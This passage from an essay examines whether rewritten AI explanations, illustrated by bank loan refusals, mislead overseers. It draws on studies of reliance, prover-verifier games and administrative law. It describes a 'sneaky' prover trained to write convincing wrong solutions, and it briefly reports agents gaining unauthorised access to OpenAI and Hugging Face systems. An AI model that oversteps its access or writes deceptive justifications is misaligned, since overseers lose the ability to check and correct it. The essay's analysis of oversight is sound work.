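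A larger experiment supports the finding about one-sided explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This result is tentative, since only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, but it suggests a danger in rewriting. If a letter says that an applicant has no debts and later that they owe too much, the compliance officer will probably look again. An editor who tidies up the letter will remove the contradiction, and the officer will no longer have that reason to check.

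### Changing only the wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the effect of rewording alone. In the experiment, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter saw no explanation, and the rest saw one in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The researchers used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three styles.

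The explanation's style had no detectable effect on people's accuracy, although the researchers had expected persuasive language to reduce it. People did follow the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had none. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase this reliance further, perhaps because they put people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why following a mostly accurate AI more often didn't make people more accurate.

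*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in the models' answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded, while the answers stayed the same. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time after long explanations and 57% after a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right answer about 75% of the time.

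Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched those probabilities. They kept only the responses where it did, such as unsure explanations for answers to which the model had given a low probability. People's estimates were then more accurate on average and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This kind of rewriting helps because it adds evidence that the reader couldn't otherwise see. But it didn't help people choose better answers themselves, since most didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with the right one.

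Tone can also affect how carefully people read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI verdict on a moral situation, with a picture and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, using words like "possibly" in some versions and "definitely" in others.

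Confident wording reduced the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. A reader with a 60% chance of reporting an error under neutral wording would have about a 48% chance under confident wording. Readers' trust in the system and agreement with its verdict hardly changed, so a bank that only surveyed its officers about trust wouldn't notice the effect.

Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that models wrote without any tampering. This is worrying because an editor can mislead an officer just by deleting the post code from the explanation. The readers in this experiment could compare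 the reasoning with the picture, but a loan file that contains the post code doesn't show whether it affected the decision.

### The format people prefer

A rewrite can also reorganise an explanation, for example by putting a plan at the top. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong compared six formats with 50 participants. They used arithmetic, logic and factual research problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats. They planted a single error in some of the texts and asked participants to find it. Reporting an error in a correct text is a false alarm.

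| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the planted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

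The most popular format had one of the highest false alarm rates, and people using it missed over 40% of the planted errors. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to locate, people most often chose the series of smaller problems, which produced the most false alarms.

These percentages come from very few judgements. Each participant looked for errors in only one text per format, so the false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could be 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in finding errors is harder to explain by chance. But GPT-5 wrote each version separately, so the versions differed in length and detail as well as layout. In the factual problems, the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats, so participants weren't looking for the same errors in every format.

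Structuring an explanation can help if the reader can interact with it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Nguyen (2025) converted ordinary chains of thought into three interactive formats and tested them with 125 participants. Participants detected 73.5% of errors in the ordinary text and 80.6% to 85.6% in the interactive versions. They did best with a graph of the reasoning, which was also the format they preferred. A bank choosing a format should still plant errors in some explanations and see whether its officers find them, because the format officers prefer may not be the one that helps them most.

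### Arguments that a program can check

Rewriting an explanation can help most when it is meant to justify a decision rather than report what caused it. A mathematical proof is the clearest example.

Proofs in ordinary papers skip steps that an expert reader can fill in. Someone who rewrites one in a formal language such as Lean has to define every object and supply every missing step. A small program, the kernel, can then check that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what the proof has already established. Given "every even number above 2 is divisible by 2" and "10 is an even number above 2", for instance, it will accept "10 is divisible by 2". Without the second statement, it will reject the conclusion, however obvious it looks or confidently it is worded.

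In December 2026, Anthropic released a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, along with a version in Lean. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. When a globe rotates, for example, the line through its poles stays where it is. That line is an invariant subspace, meaning that the operator never moves a point out of it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, a space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. An internal Claude model found an operator that has none.

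Antipov reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research", 2026) that the proof had passed a machine check. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a more thorough check. The auditors rebuilt the Lean version in isolation and ran it through three separate kernels, all of which accepted it. They found no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean, and no axioms beyond three standard ones.

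They also compared the formal statement with the original problem, which a kernel can't do. A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but the file might contain the wrong statement. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces, so a proof of a formal statement about Banach spaces could have passed every kernel without settling the open question. Go Check Yourself confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces.

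A person or program can usefully rewrite an argument without having found it. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude took 11 days to translate Andrew Wiles's decades-old proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Nobody is likely to read all that code, but a reader who understands the theorem's statement and trusts Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, can rely on the result without being able to follow Wiles's argument. This is an extreme case of rewriting that makes existing information usable.

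### Training models to write checkable solutions

Most arguments have no formal version, so researchers have also tried to make ordinary written solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model at OpenAI to get the right answers to school maths problems, with no reward for clarity. Its answers improved, but its solutions became hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

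They then trained two models against each other. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether each one is correct. In some rounds of the game the prover has a "helpful" role and earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In others it has a "sneaky" role and earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier learns from both. If v(x, z) is the verifier's score for solution z to problem x, the ideal result is

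v(x, z) = 1 for every solution from the helpful prover, all of them correct

v(x, z′) = 0 for every wrong solution z′ that a sneaky prover could write

As training went on, the sneaky prover needed more attempts to fool the verifier. People also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only a small model had served as the verifier in training. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors grew subtler, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have had design flaws.

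The prover, which wrote the clearer solutions, got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggested that one model could solve the problem and a second could rewrite its solution for the reader.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a solver, froze it, and then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller model could check them. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator's versions got 56.9%, so the rewriting lost almost no accuracy. A single model trained the older way got 22.3%.

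This is almost exactly the kind of rewriting in the bank example, since the solver's answer is fixed before the translator starts. Kim and Lee report that the translator was "faithful" 99.8% of the time, but they count a translation as faithful whenever it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it gives a completely different argument for that answer. They didn't test whether people found the new solutions easier to check, although the solutions generally became shorter and better organised.

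A translator that has to keep the answer will sometimes have to defend a wrong one. In the theoretical version of the game, it gets a higher reward for defending a wrong answer convincingly, and the verifier has to catch it. Kim and Lee's training reward partly corrects this by penalizing translations of wrong answers that are more convincing than average, but that requires knowing which answers are wrong. A bank, for example, can find out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have.

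### When the argument is right but the cause is hidden

Kirchner and colleagues state that a checkable solution lets someone verify an answer while ignoring how the model reached it. That may be enough for a theorem. The Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't show how Wiles came up with his proof, but that doesn't make the theorem any less true.

Loan decisions are different, because the bank's reasons matter even when each refusal is defensible. Some parts of a refusal letter are easy to check. If the bank's policy allows it to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, a simple program can check the arithmetic and confirm that the rule applies. But no program can prove that an applicant is a bad risk, since that depends on what the applicant will do.

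Suppose 100 applicants exceed the limit, 50 from each of two neighbourhoods, and their finances are otherwise alike. The model refuses 45 from the first neighbourhood and 15 from the second. An editor then rewrites all 60 refusal letters so that each proves the applicant was over the limit. Every proof is correct, so the compliance officer could check them all and find nothing wrong. To see that the neighbourhood made a difference, the officer would have to look at the 40 people over the limit whom the model approved.

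## Should rules require reasons to be fixed before the decision?

When someone challenges a decision by a US government agency, the court judges it only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. If those reasons are inadequate, the agency's lawyers can't save the decision by offering better ones. Lawyers call this the Chenery rule, after a dispute that reached the Supreme Court twice, in 1943 and 1947. The agency must settle its reasons by the time it acts, but it doesn't have to write them before it decides.

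### The same result for new reasons

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was supervising the reorganisation of a holding company called Federal Water Service Corporation. While the SEC considered successive plans, the company's managers bought some of its preferred stock. One plan would have converted those shares into more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The managers hadn't committed fraud or hidden their purchases, but the SEC wouldn't approve the plan unless they gave up the stock in return for what they had paid for it, plus dividends.

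The SEC thought courts already prohibited this kind of trading by managers. In 1943, the Supreme Court found that they didn't. It refused to consider whether some other reason might justify the SEC's order, because Congress had given that judgement to the SEC, not the courts.

When the case went back to the SEC, the agency reached the same result for new reasons, based on holding-company law and its own experience of reorganisations. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC could do this and upheld the new order. The Court's earlier ruling had meant only that the old order couldn't stand on the old reasons.

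The managers still lost. The rule didn't stop the SEC from looking for new reasons for a conclusion it had already reached, and the accountability experiments suggest that people who have committed to a position mostly look for reasons why they were right. But the rule did make the SEC decide again, on grounds that a court could review.

Courts still apply the rule. The Fifth Circuit's *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) concerned a doctor who asked the department to reconsider a report about him in a national database. The department replied that he wasn't eligible for reconsideration. After he sued, it told the court that it had examined his new evidence and rejected it. The court ignored this explanation because the department had never given it to the doctor. Anyone who read only the later explanation would have thought the department had given him the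 review it originally refused.

### Two memoranda about one decision

The most important recent case is about DACA, a programme for people who had come to the US as children without authorisation. It let about 700,000 of them stay and work there for renewable two-year periods. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, decided to end it because the attorney general had concluded that it was illegal. A court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to produce a fuller one.

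Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a new memorandum that left Duke's decision in place. She agreed that the programme was illegal, and argued that even if it was only legally doubtful, ending it would avoid litigation and protect confidence in the law. She also gave policy reasons, including that Congress should make such changes and that the government should signal firm enforcement.

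In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the reasons that Nielsen had added. An agency whose explanation falls short can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision. A new decision can rest on new reasons, but the agency has to follow the procedures for making one. Nielsen had chosen to explain Duke's decision, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons.

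The majority then found those reasons inadequate. The legal problem the attorney general had relied on concerned benefits such as work permits. Duke could have ended the benefits and kept the protection from deportation, but she hadn't discussed that option or considered how much people had come to depend on the programme.

Suppose a bank had to follow the same rule. It refuses an applicant because of low income, and the applicant shows that the bank misread a payslip. The bank could defend the refusal by explaining how it calculated the income. If it wanted to rely on the applicant's debts instead, it would have to reopen the application, decide again, and send a new letter that the applicant could answer.

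### Is a new decision just a formality?

The U.S. Supreme Court (2020) argued that insisting on a new decision lets the public respond to the agency's reasons in time, gives people confidence that the reasons aren't just convenient in court, and spares challengers from having to contest reasons that keep changing.

Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, defends the accountability argument by looking at what the government told the public about ending DACA. He was one of the lawyers for the people challenging the decision. In 2017, officials insisted that the law gave them no choice. Nielsen later wrote that she would end DACA whether or not it was legal, but her memorandum looked like just another court document. Eidelson searched a database of nearly 3,000 American newspapers for the week after she issued it and found no mention of it.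 If the Court had accepted her reasons, the government could have ended the programme on grounds it had barely had to defend in public.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented. He thought the rule existed to stop lawyers and judges from inventing reasons that the responsible official had never given. Nielsen was the responsible official, so he saw little sense in ignoring her explanation and sending the case back for the same department to explain itself again. He argued that the department could relabel her memorandum, and that the only practical effect would be some delay.

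That prediction was wrong. Eidelson reports that the department didn't stick to Nielsen's reasons after the ruling, and DACA survived. But this is only one case, and an unusually prominent one. He concedes that most agency decisions attract so little public interest that sending them back for the sake of political accountability would be a waste.

*Chenery Unmasked* objects more broadly that the rule is too absolute. Relying on a later reason is sometimes sensible, and courts already evade the rule when it is inconvenient. The Constitution doesn't require the rule, so courts could replace it with a more flexible standard. Eidelson cites research by Nicholas Bagley that supports the point about evasion, finding that every federal appeals court has upheld unsound decisions when it was confident the agency would decide the same way again. This saves time, but judges have to predict what the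 agency would do. In the DACA case, the government itself told the Court there was no reason to think its position would change.

A false reason can also satisfy the rule if an official gives it on time. In 2019 the Supreme Court considered a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary had said from the start that the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the Court concluded that this reason was a pretext.

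### From agencies to algorithms

Some arguments for the Chenery rule don't apply to a bank. Congress hasn't given the bank a decision that courts must leave to it, and few loan refusals could start a public debate. But like someone challenging an agency, an applicant who disputes a refusal has to respond to new reasons each time the bank changes them. Even Kavanaugh accepted that courts may need to be stricter about later explanations when an agency rules on an individual's rights, and a loan refusal is more like that kind of ruling than a national policy.

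Requiring a new decision would do less to restrain a bank than a government official. Nielsen would have had to take public responsibility for ending DACA, but the bank could rerun its model in seconds, refuse the application again and generate new reasons. A new decision would be a stronger check if the bank first changed how it decided. For example, it could hide the post code from the model, or give the file and the applicant's reply to someone who hadn't seen the original refusal.

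A court can't rerun Duke's decision with one fact changed, so it relies partly on when she gave her reasons. The bank can rerun its model, so the best evidence of why it refused someone may come after the refusal. A rule that excluded everything written after the decision would exclude a rerun showing that the post code was decisive.

The Chenery rule stops an agency from defending its decision with new reasons, which is narrower than banning new evidence. A bank could follow the same principle by accepting, at any time, evidence that its explanation for a refusal was wrong, but allowing new arguments for the refusal only if it decides again.

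### What lenders have to explain now

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders that refuse credit have to give applicants the specific, principal reasons. The reasons must be accurate, but the law doesn't require lenders to write them before they decide. Lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant their decision.

In its official commentary on the regulation that implements the Act, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (*Comment for 1002.9*). If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that the person reviewed. If a bank's model relied on the post code, the bank can't lawfully give "income" as the reason in its letter, even if that sounds better.

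But the bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hadn't lived there long enough. It also has some choice about which reasons to report. Many credit-scoring systems give points for each factor and add them up. The commentary lets the lender compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

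| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Debts | 15 | 22 | 31 |
| Time at address | 10 | 14 | 15 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in income (10 points) when compared with people who just passed, but in debts (16 points) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are true, but a bank that picks the comparison method after each refusal can also pick the main reason. Choosing one method in advance and using it for everyone would be safer.

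The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they couldn't use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to check how accurate the approximations were, which might be impossible for some models.

The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on refusal notices and dozens of other documents. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and scale back enforcement. It didn't single out this guidance as a misreading of the law, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The Act and the regulation still require accurate reasons, so a lender that relies on a faulty post-hoc method can still break the law. But lenders no longer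 have the bureau's explicit warning that they must check these methods, and they are less likely to face a bureau investigation.

An accurate reason can still hide a problem. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* covered a warning from the US Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A refusal letter that gives "rental history" as the reason might be correct, but the applicant couldn't tell from it whether the records had served as a proxy for race.

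From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Seeing and correcting the data would help the applicant with the misread payslip, but an applicant who finds their post code in the data still won't know whether it was the reason for the refusal.

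European law comes closer to requiring that. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The Court suggested that the company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which an overseer can test by rerunning the check with those data. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

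The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them relies on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

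Under all these rights, the company may write its explanation after the decision, so the rights depend on someone being able to check it. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter and O'Keefe (2026) argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that more capable AI mustn't come at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it. The article opens with incidents from 2026, including one in which OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computer systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

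If Winter and O'Keefe are right, rules about the timing of explanations can't make up for a system that nobody can examine. The bank could keep every word its model wrote and still be unable to check whether the words were true. The CFPB addressed this more directly in its withdrawn circular by telling lenders not to use such a model at all.

### How scientists handle changes of plan

In science, too, a researcher can look at the data, find a hypothesis that fits, and write the paper as though they had been testing it all along. To prevent this, many researchers now preregister their studies by putting a dated plan on public record before they see the data. They can still change the analysis or explore unexpected results, but they are supposed to label anything that wasn't in the plan.

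Some journals go further and offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared these with ordinary psychology papers. The results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports.

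Researchers changing their hypotheses afterwards can't explain the whole gap. Ordinary journals also tend to reject negative results, and researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. Many of the registered reports tried to repeat earlier studies, but even among the 30 that didn't, only half supported the hypothesis. Since researchers can't be right 96% of the time, the ordinary papers must leave out many failures, and a reader of any one paper couldn't see this.

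Researchers who put a plan on record may still depart from it without saying so. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 early preregistered studies from one psychology journal with their plans. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its changes and nine disclosed none. The comparison was possible only because the original plans still existed.

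Asking a model to explain itself before it answers is weaker than preregistration. Researchers write their plans before the data exist, but the model has already received the whole application when it writes its reasons. The bank would come closer to preregistration if it fixed its lending criteria, and its method for selecting reasons, before the application arrived. An overseer could then check whether the bank had applied the same criteria to everyone.

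### Three rules for the bank

Suppose the bank is choosing a rule for its own explanations. It could accept only what the model wrote before deciding, let staff revise explanations freely, or preserve the original and let staff add dated amendments that each cite the evidence for the change.

If the bank accepts only explanations written before the decision, nobody can tailor them to a complaint. But a model may settle on its answer before it starts writing, so an early explanation can still be a rationalization. Any mistakes would also have to stay on file. The bank would have a reason to make its explanations vague, or to list every possible objection to the applicant in case it needed one later. Many credit-scoring systems don't write any reasoning, so the bank would have to replace them or attach a language model whose text had no effect on the score.

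Allowing staff to revise their explanations freely takes the least effort, and they can correct a mistake as soon as they find it. But if they overwrite the original, an overseer can't tell a correction from a cover-up. The doctor in the Fifth Circuit case still had the department's first letter, so he could show that it had changed its explanation.

An invented example shows what each rule might do. Among 100 refusals, the model's first explanation is wrong in 20. Staff rerun the applications and correct 15 of these. They also find 10 explanations that correctly blame the post code, and change them to "income" because that is less embarrassing. The compliance officer would be left with:

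| Rule | Wrong explanations out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Explanation written first, no changes | 20 |
| Free revision | 15 |
| Original with amendments, nobody checks them | 15 |
| Original with amendments, officer checks all 25 | 5 |

Free revision makes the explanations more accurate on average, but it removes the 10 that the officer most needs to see. With amendments, the officer can repeat the reruns behind all 25 changes, reject the 10 that fail, and go back to the original text in those cases. If nobody makes these checks, keeping the original makes no difference to the result. To find the five mistakes that nobody noticed, the officer would still have to test a sample of the unamended explanations.

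The rule is also the most expensive of the three. The bank has to keep the application, the exact version of the model, its settings and the original explanation so that an officer can repeat a rerun. This takes staff time and means storing sensitive personal data for longer. The law may not require anyone to keep this material. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they have to keep.

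Staff could defeat the rule in several ways. They might change an explanation without recording it, as many of the psychologists did with their plans, so the bank's software should prevent anyone from overwriting the original. They might run 20 tests and cite only the one they liked, so the record should include every test. If they know the original will be permanent, they might also instruct the model to write a bland explanation from the start. That wouldn't show up in a log of amendments, but the officer could look for it by comparing explanations with reruns.

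An amendment can also correct the explanation but leave an unjustified refusal in place. If a rerun shows that the post code caused the refusal, the bank should record that and then reconsider the application without the post code. Staff who want to defend the refusal by citing the applicant's debts, which the model never considered, are in the same position as Nielsen. They should make a new decision, dated the day they make it, and give the applicant a chance to respond.
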